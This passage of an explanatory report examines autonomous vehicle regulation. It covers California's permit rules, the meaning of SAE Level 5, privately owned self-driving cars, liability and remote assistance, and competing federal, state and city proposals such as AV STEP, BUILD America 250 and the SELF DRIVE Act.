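California's rules set few standards for the evidence a company needs to have a restriction lifted. The company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied. The rules set no deadline for this decision and no minimum test mileage, although a company adding freeways for the first time must drive at least 25,000 test miles.

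More miles would be a poor requirement because most freeway miles contain no closure. The DMV could count closures instead. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 300 closures without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars fail at fewer than one in 100. For fewer than one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. These have to be different closures, since 300 passes through the same set of cones show little about how the cars would handle another closure. A specialist behind the wheel would intervene before the car entered a closure, so engineers would have to count as an error any case where the software was about to enter.

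After that, the company could restart with a few cars in one city. This would limit the harm if the fix is incomplete, but a month without incidents would be little evidence that the fix works. After Waymo's freeway service returned in July, it ran for about 14 weeks before the incidents that led to the ban. A much smaller fleet would have encountered far fewer closures in that time.

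## From limited areas to Level 5 and private ownership

A company that kept adding roads, cities and weather conditions would eventually approach Level 5, where an ADS has no ODD limits. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) requires only what "a typically skilled human driver" could reasonably do in a conventional vehicle. This wording leaves unclear whether a Level 5 car must handle a flooded road, an unmapped track or a blizzard. Popular descriptions make Level 5 sound harder than it is. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, describes a Level 5 car as one that "can drive everywhere in all conditions".

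### Three hard trips

J3016 lists flooded roads among the conditions that may stop a Level 5 vehicle. But most people would drive slowly through an inch of standing water, so a Level 5 ADS has to judge roughly how deep the water is rather than stop at every large puddle. A person who found the road impassable would also turn around and try another one. J3016 doesn't clearly require this, because it treats route choice as separate from the driving task. However, its example of a Level 5 vehicle "automatically navigates" to the destination, and a car that waited for hours when a detour was open would hardly fit that description.

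J3016's definition of Level 5 covers public roads anywhere in the vehicle's region, mapped or not, but its example covers only "all mapped roads in the US that are navigable by a human driver". A company could therefore cite the example to exclude an unmapped forest road that a critic could include under the definition. J3016 also doesn't specify which conventional vehicle to use for comparison, which matters because a pickup may manage a steep gravel road that stops a sedan. The fairest comparison is with a person driving the same vehicle.

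A Level 5 car may pull over during a white-out, but it has to continue once a person could reasonably drive again. People in Minnesota routinely drive in snow that would keep a Floridian at home, and J3016 doesn't specify how large a "region of the world" is or whose skills are typical there. Under any reading, a car that pulled over as soon as it started snowing and waited for dry pavement would still have an ODD limit.

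### Why no list of tests can establish Level 5

Since a level reflects the manufacturer's design intent, a Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 just because it meets one road it cannot handle. A claim of Level 5 is therefore very hard to check, because neither a single failure nor any number of passed tests is conclusive.

An exhaustive list would also be far too long. If engineers described driving with 30 conditions, such as surface, light and traffic, and allowed four values for each, there would be 4^30, or about 1.15 billion billion, combinations. Running each combination once would take about 36,500 years at a million simulations per second. Engineers could test pairs of conditions instead, but even the full list would omit conditions that nobody had thought of.

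Random sampling could support a weaker claim. The United States has about 4.2 million miles of public road. Suppose an independent body divides these roads into one-mile stretches and picks 3,000 at random, and the ADS drives them all without an error. By the 3/n rule, the company could then be 95 percent confident that the ADS fails on fewer than one stretch in 1,000. The ADS could still fail on up to 4,200 stretches nationwide, and the result would apply only to the weather on the test days. A claim about snow would need another 3,000 stretches in snow. California requires companies to test throughout the intended ODD but does not require a random sample, so a company can choose easier roads within it.

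### Approving a very wide Level 4 domain

A regulator doesn't have to decide whether a vehicle has reached Level 5. The California DMV requires every applicant for deployment to state an ODD and the conditions its vehicles cannot handle, with no exception for Level 5. A hypothetical company with a nearly unlimited ADS could apply for a very wide ODD with a short list of exclusions.

| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
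|---|---|---|
| Roads | Every public road on the current state map | Unmapped roads and river crossings without a bridge |
| Water | Still water up to 4 inches deep | Deeper or moving water, or water of unknown depth |
| Snow and ice | Snow on plowed roads | White-outs and glare ice |
| Fog | At least 150 feet of visibility | Thicker fog |
| Hours | All | None |

For each exclusion, the company would have to show that the vehicle recognizes the condition and stops safely. The regulator could test both abilities, whereas it cannot test the claim that a car can drive anywhere. The company could later apply to remove exclusions one at a time. Its cars would remain at Level 4, although a passenger might notice a limit only once or twice each winter.

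California's procedure does not suit such a wide area well. The company would have to notify local authorities across 58 counties and more than 480 cities, and list every public road where its vehicles would operate. The minimum of 50,000 driverless miles would also be very low for a state with more than 170,000 miles of public road. Even if the cars never repeated a mile, they would cover less than a third of it.

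### Four views on whether Level 5 will come

General Motors (GM) plans a "deliberate, domain-by-domain rollout", in which it validates each capability before expanding into the next domain (Harber, 2026, *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM*). In October 2026, GM said its eventual aim was vehicles that can take themselves or their occupants wherever they need to go.

If progress were steady, the remaining limits would become unimportant long before they disappeared. Suppose a company's cars can make half of all trips, and the share they cannot make halves each year. After nine years, they could not make about one trip in 1,000, or roughly one a year for a person who makes three trips a day. But progress may not be steady, because the last trips are on roads with little traffic and in rare weather, so they supply little test data and little revenue. A company may reasonably stop before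 it gets to them. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction also shows that a company can add a domain and later lose it.

Elon Musk expects a general driving model to make most of these steps unnecessary. In July 2020, he told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla would have the basic functionality for Level 5 by the end of that year. The argument is that an AI model trained on driving from many places learns skills that carry over to new ones, much as a person who learned to drive in Ohio can drive in Oregon. The best evidence for this argument is how widely Tesla owners already use FSD. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) also notes that the system is still Level 2 and that the driver is responsible.

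But a system that can drive almost anywhere may still be unsafe there without supervision. Suppose an ADS makes an error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if no one intervened. It would complete 99.9 percent of 10-mile trips without such an error, and its owner might go a year without seeing one. Without supervision, it would crash about 30 times as often as human drivers have police-reported crashes. Tesla now restricts unsupervised driving to small areas, so it has not skipped the stages either. A general model may still shorten them, and the spread of Tesla's Robotaxi service to six metropolitan areas by October 2026 is modest evidence that it can.

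Others consider Level 5 unnecessary. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in November 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints. A robotaxi company can earn money without removing them all by choosing dense areas and declining other trips. If a car makes 20 paid trips a day in a city and three in a village, it has to charge almost seven times as much per trip in the village to earn the same revenue. The plans Toyota (2026) and Waymo announced on October 30 also refer to Level 4 vehicles, including for other countries.

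The strongest reply is that, for people who cannot drive, only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for drivers, as SAE International points out. A robotaxi service 50 miles away does not help a blind person in a village. A very wide Level 4 domain could meet most of that person's needs, but a company may have no commercial reason to offer it. In that case, a public subsidy or a service obligation may help more than better software.

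Another view is that rare situations will always need a person's help. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote in November 2023 that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that reducing this further would save little money. The economic argument is strong because new kinds of roadworks, vehicles and police instructions will keep appearing, and a minute of a person's time costs less than months of engineering for an event that may not recur.

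However, permanent remote assistance would not rule out Level 5. SAE allows remote assistants at both Level 4 and Level 5, provided that the ADS still does the driving and can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. But on a mountain road with no phone signal, a remote assistant would never receive the car's request for help, and a Level 5 car would have to manage alone whenever an ordinary driver could. Remote assistance can therefore make a nearly unlimited service practical, but it can't compensate for every limitation of the ADS.

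### Plans for privately owned cars

Selling cars to the public is a separate step from widening the ODD. A manufacturer could sell a car that drives itself only on freeways, or develop one that drives itself almost anywhere and use it only in its own fleet.

| Company | Plan | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Owners add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet | Target of the second quarter of 2027 |
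| GM | Owners can look away from the road on highways | Due in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ |
| GM | "Mission Mode": cars run errands with nobody inside | No date |
| Toyota and Waymo | Autonomous driving technology for personally owned Toyotas | Under study, with no product or date |

Tesla aims to let owners' cars drive unsupervised in 2027, but only where its robotaxis already operate, mostly on low-speed routes in small parts of cities. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Ashok Elluswamy set this target on an earnings call. By contrast, Musk had been selling customers a car that would take them anywhere while they slept since 2016. The new plan is a cautious first step because Tesla would control the trips, but it would not control how owners looked after their cars between trips.

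GM announced its eyes-off system in October 2025. It builds on Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system whose users had driven 700 million miles by then, according to Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025). Those miles are useful for finding unusual situations, but a person was watching the road throughout.

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reported that GM's test vehicles had covered more than five million miles in eight months. The vehicles have backup steering, braking and power. Coverage of the original plan described a system that would work on about 600,000 miles of mapped highway but still need a person for off-ramps and complex city streets. GM said in March 2026 that it would add driveway-to-driveway trips later. In October, it extended its plans to pickups and gasoline SUVs, as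 Compton (2026) also reported in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*. GM sells far more of these than of the expensive electric Escalade, so a fault could affect many more people. GM has not given a date for the pickups and gasoline SUVs or a price for the system.

GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, said, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." He wants to avoid depending on a driver who has stopped watching the road to take over suddenly. He describes GM's system as safe without continuous supervision, but that description could also fit a Level 3 system, which does not need continuous supervision either. The system qualifies as Level 4 only if the car always reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, even if the owner is asleep when the highway ends.

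The label also affects GM's duties in California. With a Level 3 car, the company has to report when a system failure makes the person take over. With a Level 4 car, it reports immobilizations instead and must staff the emergency telephone line.

### Maintenance, updates and permits

SAE makes the driver or dispatcher responsible for checking that a vehicle is ready before the ADS starts driving, but notes that someone else may do the check. In a robotaxi fleet, the company's mechanics and cleaners can check each vehicle every day. A private owner may leave road salt on a camera, mount a bicycle rack in front of a sensor or keep driving on worn tires.

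Worn tires can be as dangerous as a software fault. If worn tires on a wet road reduce a car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 65 miles per hour grows from about 85 meters to about 120. A manufacturer can't assume that the owner has followed the maintenance schedule, so it has to design the ADS to detect poor grip and blocked sensors, then slow down or refuse to drive. Waymo's crash record is also only indirect evidence of how safe a car with the same software would be if nobody had inspected it for six months.

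In California, the manufacturer must certify that it will provide ADS updates at least once a year or as safety requires, and in time for changes in traffic law. It must keep maps current and tell owners how to get the updates. If a private car lacks a released, fully validated update, the manufacturer must block the car's ADS. This is a sensible precaution, but a failed download could leave someone who depends on the ADS stuck at home.

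Owners also depend on the manufacturer keeping a valid permit. If the California DMV restricts or suspends it, the manufacturer must stop the affected use and tell every owner why. A robotaxi passenger can order another company's car that day, whereas an owner has already paid for the feature. The average car on American roads is almost 13 years old, so buyers should ask who will provide updates and remote support if the manufacturer leaves the business. California's rules do not require the manufacturer to fund support for the car's whole life.

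### Teaching owners the limits

Before an owner first uses the ADS, the manufacturer must get the owner to accept an agreement about what the system can and cannot do. The California DMV also requires an education plan that covers the ODD, the controls, the indicator that shows when the ADS is driving, and the responsibilities of the owner and the manufacturer. The manual must explain how sensor damage affects the system and what to do about it. The manufacturer must describe how it will educate people who buy the car used.

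People can accept an agreement without reading it, and a friend who borrows the car may never see it. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games or watching television while the Level 2 system drives. The videos show that some people knowingly ignore a warning, but not how common this is.

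A car with a Level 4 feature might let its owner sleep on the highway but require full attention on city streets, which could make the limits harder to remember. In the safest design, the car would not leave the highway until the owner was awake and driving, and would park itself if nobody responded, so safety would not depend on the owner's memory.

California also prohibits manufacturers from advertising an ordinary car in terms that would probably lead a reasonable person to believe it is autonomous. This addresses misunderstandings that begin before the sale, which an agreement on the dashboard may be too late to correct.

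### Liability and insurance

The same company often develops a robotaxi's ADS, maintains the car and dispatches it. After a private car crashes, however, the manufacturer can blame worn tires, a missed repair or a badly fitted windshield, and the owner can blame the software. The injured person may have to wait for compensation while they argue.

In addition to the owner's usual insurance, California requires proof that the manufacturer can pay for damage its vehicles cause. This makes it more likely that money will be available but does not settle who was at fault. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first and then claims against the manufacturer is better for victims. Under a 2018 British law, an insurer can limit what it pays an owner who failed to install an update that the owner knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. That gives owners a reason to keep the software updated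 without making an injured pedestrian bear the cost.

Insurers also need evidence that does not come only from the manufacturer. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that killed a teacher while turning left. Tesla's data showed that its driver assistance was on, and Tesla also held the video. California requires that cars at Level 3 and above store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that a commercially available tool can read, and that the data be kept for three years. Full Self-Driving is Level 2, so this rule would not cover a similar crash in California.

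The DMV gets less detail about private cars than about fleets. Manufacturers must report total mileage and each immobilization, but to protect owners' privacy, they may omit when and where a private car got stuck and which car it was. The DMV could calculate how often the cars get stuck, but it might not notice that they keep stopping at the same junction. Reporting an approximate location, such as the county and type of road, would protect privacy almost as well and give the DMV more information.

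### Remote help for cars outside a fleet

The company must still help emergency crews after it sells the car. Its staff must answer the emergency line whenever one of its Level 4 or 5 cars under 10,001 pounds is on a public road. California's two-minute rule for clearing an emergency area refers to the manufacturer's "fleet", so it is unclear whether the rule covers cars the company has sold.

Routine remote assistance might be affordable. If a manufacturer had sold a million cars that each drove themselves 30 miles a day and requested help every 1,000 miles, they would make 30,000 requests a day. At one minute each, those requests would take 500 hours of work a day, which would require an average of 21 agents at a time. The company would need more agents at rush hour, and far more in a snowstorm that stopped thousands of cars at once.

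Cars that remote staff cannot free would be a larger problem. If one request in 100 ended with a stranded car, the company would have 300 to recover every day. A robotaxi company can keep crews near its service area, but privately owned cars could be anywhere their owners live or travel. A car on an errand might have nobody inside to call a tow truck or move it out of the lane. Before offering Mission Mode, GM would need to arrange recovery contracts wherever the cars may travel empty, or limit those trips to places a crew can reach quickly.

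## Proposals for stricter or looser gates

If private cars can drive themselves, the technology will spread far beyond the cities that robotaxi companies prepare, so it will matter more how strict the gates are and who controls them. Developers complain that the current rules are slow and differ from state to state. Unions, cities and safety groups think companies already pass the gates too easily.

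### Deploying cars that are slightly safer than people

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known argument for a looser gate. Kalra and Groves modeled road deaths if companies could sell automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and if companies had to wait until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, waiting saved no lives under any set of conditions they tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The early policy also led to fewer deaths in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, had made the same case in 2016, saying "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect," according to RAND's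 *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

A much simpler calculation than RAND's shows where the saved lives come from. Suppose human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and the automated share of driving grows by two percentage points a year after launch. Under the early policy, cars launch now at 10 percent safer than human drivers and improve by eight points a year until they are 90 percent safer. Under the strict policy, they launch ten years later, already 90 percent safer.

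| Policy | Deaths prevented in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Launch now at 10 percent safer | 321,000 |
| Launch in ten years at 90 percent safer | 151,000 |
| Launch now, but a public backlash halves adoption | 160,000 |

The early policy prevents only about 26,000 deaths in the first ten years. Most of its advantage comes later, because more people already have automated cars by then. The argument therefore depends on adoption continuing to grow. If early crashes frighten buyers and halve the growth, the advantage almost disappears, as the third row shows. It also shrinks if supervised testing can make the cars 90 percent safer in less than ten years.

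A total also doesn't show who dies. The imagined robotaxi fleet that injured fewer people overall but more pedestrians would easily pass a 10 percent gate. Unlike the passengers, those pedestrians did not choose to take part. Someone who cares only about total deaths can accept that, but many people would object even if the total fell.

A looser gate is also harder to check. Using the human rate of police-reported crashes as the benchmark, an even chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that a car is safer than human drivers takes about 1.2 million miles of driving if the car is truly 75 percent safer, and about 67 million if it is 10 percent safer. A regulator that adopted the 10 percent gate would mostly have to trust the company's prediction.

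The dispute is largely out of date for ordinary streets where Waymo operates, because its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark. It still matters for freeways and for companies with short records.

### AV STEP, a federal review in two steps

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, NHTSA formally proposed a stricter approach called AV STEP. The proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), describes a voluntary program with two steps. Step 1 would cover vehicles with trained staff who continuously watch the automated driving system (ADS) and can take control. Step 2 would cover vehicles that drive without such staff. A company could enter at either step.

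Each applicant would submit a safety case, and an independent assessor would examine it and check whether the company followed industry standards. NHTSA would then write a letter setting the locations, the duration and the maximum number of vehicles. It could later lower that number, or raise it as the company met performance benchmarks. Companies would report at regular intervals and after certain events, and NHTSA would publish much of what it received. NHTSA stressed that admission would not mean a vehicle was safe, because no available test could determine whether it was.

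Two of these features would have filled gaps, because Waymo's own employees check its safety case and California doesn't require approval for a larger fleet.

A third feature, NHTSA's proposed ban on public passengers in any trip that relied on supervising staff, was more doubtful. NHTSA reasoned that a system that still needs such staff is immature and that they may stop paying attention. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, warned that the ban could push companies to remove staff too soon. Waymo's history supports the alliance, since the company spent more than two years learning from invited riders with safety drivers still on board. Banning only fares at this step, as California does during testing, would reduce the commercial pressure and still allow such trials, though the alliance opposed that ban too.

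The alliance's main complaint was that, for most applicants, the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of participating. For example, it objected to reporting traffic violations that no officer had ticketed and crashes that happened with the ADS switched off. It also wanted companies to certify their own safety cases, which would have removed the strictest part of the program.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, citing the comments it had received and its progress on other projects. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had hoped to oversee a large share of automated driving, but the industry's response suggested that few companies would join the program. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, had asked NHTSA to make it mandatory, arguing that unproven technology should not operate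 on unpredictable public roads.

As the council had pointed out, the program's basic weakness is that a company with a weak safety case can stay out, while one with a strong case has little to fear from an assessor. NHTSA could have attracted more applicants by requiring less, but joining would then have been weaker evidence of safety. A mandatory version would probably need a new law, since companies can now put vehicles that meet the FMVSS on the road without NHTSA's approval.

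### A driving test for software

American states license teenagers in stages. A learner drives with an adult, then gets a license that may prohibit night driving or young passengers, and later gets a full license. An automated driving system could go through similar stages, with a public examiner testing it before each one.

Companies already follow most of this sequence. The examiner would be new, and would give officials some evidence that did not come from the applicant.

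A road test for people is short because the examiner checks a few skills and can assume others that nearly all people share. A 16-year-old who merges and parks correctly also knows that a child may follow a ball into the street, that thick smoke is a reason to stop, and that a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. An ADS can pass the same test without those other skills. The Zoox robotaxi that drove into a fire scene, for example, could probably have passed the parking part of the test.

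If an automated driving system (ADS) passed a test by mistake, it would put thousands of cars with the same fault on the road instead of one bad driver. The next software update may also make the test result obsolete. However, an examiner can test an ADS in thousands of simulated situations in a day.

A test could still be useful as a minimum requirement. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after crashes in Texas. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), each crash involved changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, or responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. An examiner would check all of these skills in a learner driver. If Avride's cars failed at them regularly, even a fairly basic test might have caught this.

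The federal government is considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Sidley describes a planned rule based on "behavioral competency", the ability to handle a particular driving task. NHTSA would identify how to test each competency and which measurements predict its effect on safety. Those measurements matter most because nobody yet knows how well a passing score predicts fewer crashes.

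### Trucks in the BUILD America 250 bill

Congress has come closest to agreement on trucks. The BUILD America 250 bill would renew federal road and transit funding for five years, at a cost of $580 billion, and create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarizes a bill that only a House committee had approved, by 62 votes to 2 on May 22. The framework covers vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and vehicles that carry many passengers or hazardous materials, but not most robotaxis (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*).

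The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a national safety standard. A manufacturer would have to show, in a documented safety case, that its truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The bill would also:

- require a person on board when a vehicle carries mainly children, or hazardous materials that need a warning placard;
- require remote drivers to hold the right license and to work in the United States, and count the time they spend monitoring trucks toward legal limits on driving hours;
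- create a committee of companies, unions, police, insurers, safety advocates and others to recommend further rules, including how many trucks one remote worker may oversee.

Marc Scribner, a transportation analyst at the free-market Reason Foundation, told Reason (2026) that fixed performance standards suit this technology poorly because nobody agrees on what to measure or how to test it. But someone would still have to judge the bill's comparison with human drivers. Truck developers have driven too few miles for fatal crash rates to settle that comparison, so the department would need enough skilled reviewers to reject a weak safety case.

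AVIA, the trade association for autonomous vehicle developers, supports the bill because national standards would give companies enough certainty to invest. Some safety advocates oppose it. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) summarizes their view that the bill weakens truck safety standards and allows a rapid rollout of untested vehicles.

The bill's progress now depends mostly on disputes over road and transit money. The full House did not vote on it before the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress then extended the existing programs from September 30 to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). After the Democrats won the House in November, the advocacy group Transportation for America asked them to abandon the bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead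 the committee, replied that he would not start from scratch because there was no time, Wilson reported. If this Congress ends in early January without passing the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Cars in the SELF DRIVE bill

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a similar framework for passenger cars. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced the bill on February 5. It would have NHTSA write rules for automated driving and let manufacturers remove the steering wheel and pedals.

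Five days later, a subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reported that every Democrat voted against it because they thought it was too early to override state safety powers. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted no, but still expected the parties to reach an agreement, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The full committee had not reached one by June. From January, supporters will need Democratic votes.

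A separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would raise the annual limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. That would remove an obstacle for companies that want tens of thousands of robotaxis without steering wheels, but rare faults could cause harm much more often. Cruise estimated that the fault behind its 2023 crash might cause serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 100 miles a day, a fleet of 2,500 would have such a crash every 40 to 400 days, and a fleet of 90,000 every 1 to 11 days. Congress could let NHTSA raise each company's limit in steps, as AV STEP would have done.

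Another bill would give NHTSA one year to decide on an exemption, Inside Global Tech reported. The deadline would protect a company whose application the agency left unanswered, but it would not have helped Zoox, which applied in September 2025 and got its answer the following July.

### Overriding state rules

Both frameworks would limit what states can regulate, which is known as preemption. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that conflicting state rules on vehicle design and performance make it hard to operate nationally, especially for private cars that cross state lines. The Alliance would leave registration, licensing and traffic law to the states.

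The January draft of the SELF DRIVE bill would bar states from prohibiting the manufacture or sale of an automated vehicle if the manufacturer "develops a safety case", as quoted in Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The safety case would have to meet the bill's requirements, but this clause does not require anyone to approve it, so a company could avoid a state's ban with a safety case that no outside expert had found convincing. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress it had "grave concerns" about what Brooks (2026) called a broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority.

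The BUILD America 250 bill would confirm that existing federal powers over state truck safety laws also apply to automated trucks. The office of Rep. Fong, who sponsored the truck provisions, says they would put a federal framework over state laws that require a human driver. Sidley is more cautious and expects the bill to override at least some state rules.

The timing of federal preemption could matter as much as its scope. If states lose their powers when a bill passes, and the federal standard takes two more years, nobody would properly review new vehicles in between. Congress could avoid this by keeping state rules in force until the federal standard takes effect. Companies would have to keep following different rules in different states until then.

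### Giving cities a veto

Cities deal with blocked fire engines, but state law usually gives them little control over autonomous vehicles. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reported that traffic jams on July 4 had added to the city's complaints about the power failure. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that when NHTSA wrote to developers about first responders that month, it set no performance standard and named no company, but it asked developers to bring solutions to meetings and warned of enforcement.

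A city veto would give the decision to people who know the streets and answer to the residents. But a metropolitan area can include dozens of cities, and one refusal in the middle could split the service area for all riders. A council might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting taxi drivers. Voters may think that a good reason, but the decision would then no longer depend on the safety record.

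In Washington, D.C., where the council acts as both city and state legislature, concerns about job losses and public safety are hard to separate. Collins (2026) reported in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* that a bill to allow deployment stalled in committee in November 2026 amid questions about both. In a similar debate in New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited commercial services outside New York City, then dropped the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

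A narrower local power would fit the evidence better. During the San Francisco power failure, the city knew its dispatchers were waiting on hold, but it could not order Waymo to run fewer cars. A city could be allowed to order a temporary cut in a company's fleet whenever emergency staff cannot reach the company, with the state reviewing the order within days. This power would not let the city keep out a company whose cars cause no such problems.

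### Keeping a person on board

Unions want laws that require a trained person in every heavy truck. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, described public wariness, opposition and lawsuits as autonomous trucks move from testing into regular use.

A person on board can deal with breakdowns and stop a truck that behaves strangely. Supervision is less reliable for preventing sudden crashes, because people lose concentration when a machine drives well for hours. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg with a safety driver in the seat. Permanently requiring a person on board would also remove most of the savings that attract freight companies, so in practice it would ban driverless trucks.

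A small federal rule has come close to having that effect. It requires drivers of stopped trucks to set out warning devices on the road, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Federal regulators refused Aurora permission to use warning lights instead, and Aurora sued. It dropped the case in October 2025 and received a temporary waiver in January 2026, Inside Global Tech reported. The BUILD America 250 bill would permit lights mounted on the cab. AVIA argues that these are also safer for human drivers, who would no longer have to walk along a road with moving traffic.

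The two sides describe the job market differently. Rep. Fong's office cites a shortage of 80,000 truck drivers in 2021, projected to exceed 160,000 by 2030. By that account, automated trucks would fill vacant jobs. But the shortage does little to help a long-haul driver whose route is among the easiest to automate. The bill offers grants to support and retrain workers. Direct payments or guaranteed retraining would protect drivers' incomes more reliably than a rule that justifies their jobs on safety grounds, which becomes harder to defend as the trucks improve.

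### Who pays for delay and who bears the risk

The comments on Zoox's exemption show who expects to gain from looser gates. Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the application, as did groups for blind people, people with spinal cord injuries and disabled people in general, while organized labor was critical, according to Inside Global Tech. Each extra year of review can keep people who cannot drive dependent on relatives or scarce transport. Pedestrians near an early fleet, however, bear a risk even though they may never use the service.

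| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence needed to advance | Who pays for delay | Who bears early risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy at 10 percent safer | A regulator, relying on company predictions | A small expected gain over average drivers | Few people, because the wait is short | Riders and everyone nearby, in large numbers |
| AV STEP | NHTSA, advised by an independent assessor | A safety case and performance benchmarks | Companies that volunteer | Staff and other road users, then riders |
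| Driving test | A public examiner | A pass on chosen tasks | Companies that fail, and their customers | People in situations the test leaves out |
| BUILD America 250 | Department of Transportation | A safety case showing a truck is as safe as a human-driven one | Truck developers and shippers | People in nearby vehicles |
| SELF DRIVE | NHTSA, with less power for states | A safety case | Companies waiting for federal rules | Riders and residents of states that would have refused |
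| City veto | City officials | Whatever each city asks for | Companies and residents who want the service | Residents of cities that agree first |
| Person in every truck | Legislators | No evidence is enough unless the law changes | Truck developers and shippers | The person on board and people nearby |

Looser gates alone do not give disabled people a service they can use. A wheelchair user also needs a vehicle with a ramp and enough space, and a blind passenger needs a way to find the car at a crowded curb. In AV STEP, NHTSA asked whether to add accessibility requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considered such questions important but secondary to the safety case. The BUILD America 250 bill would order a study.
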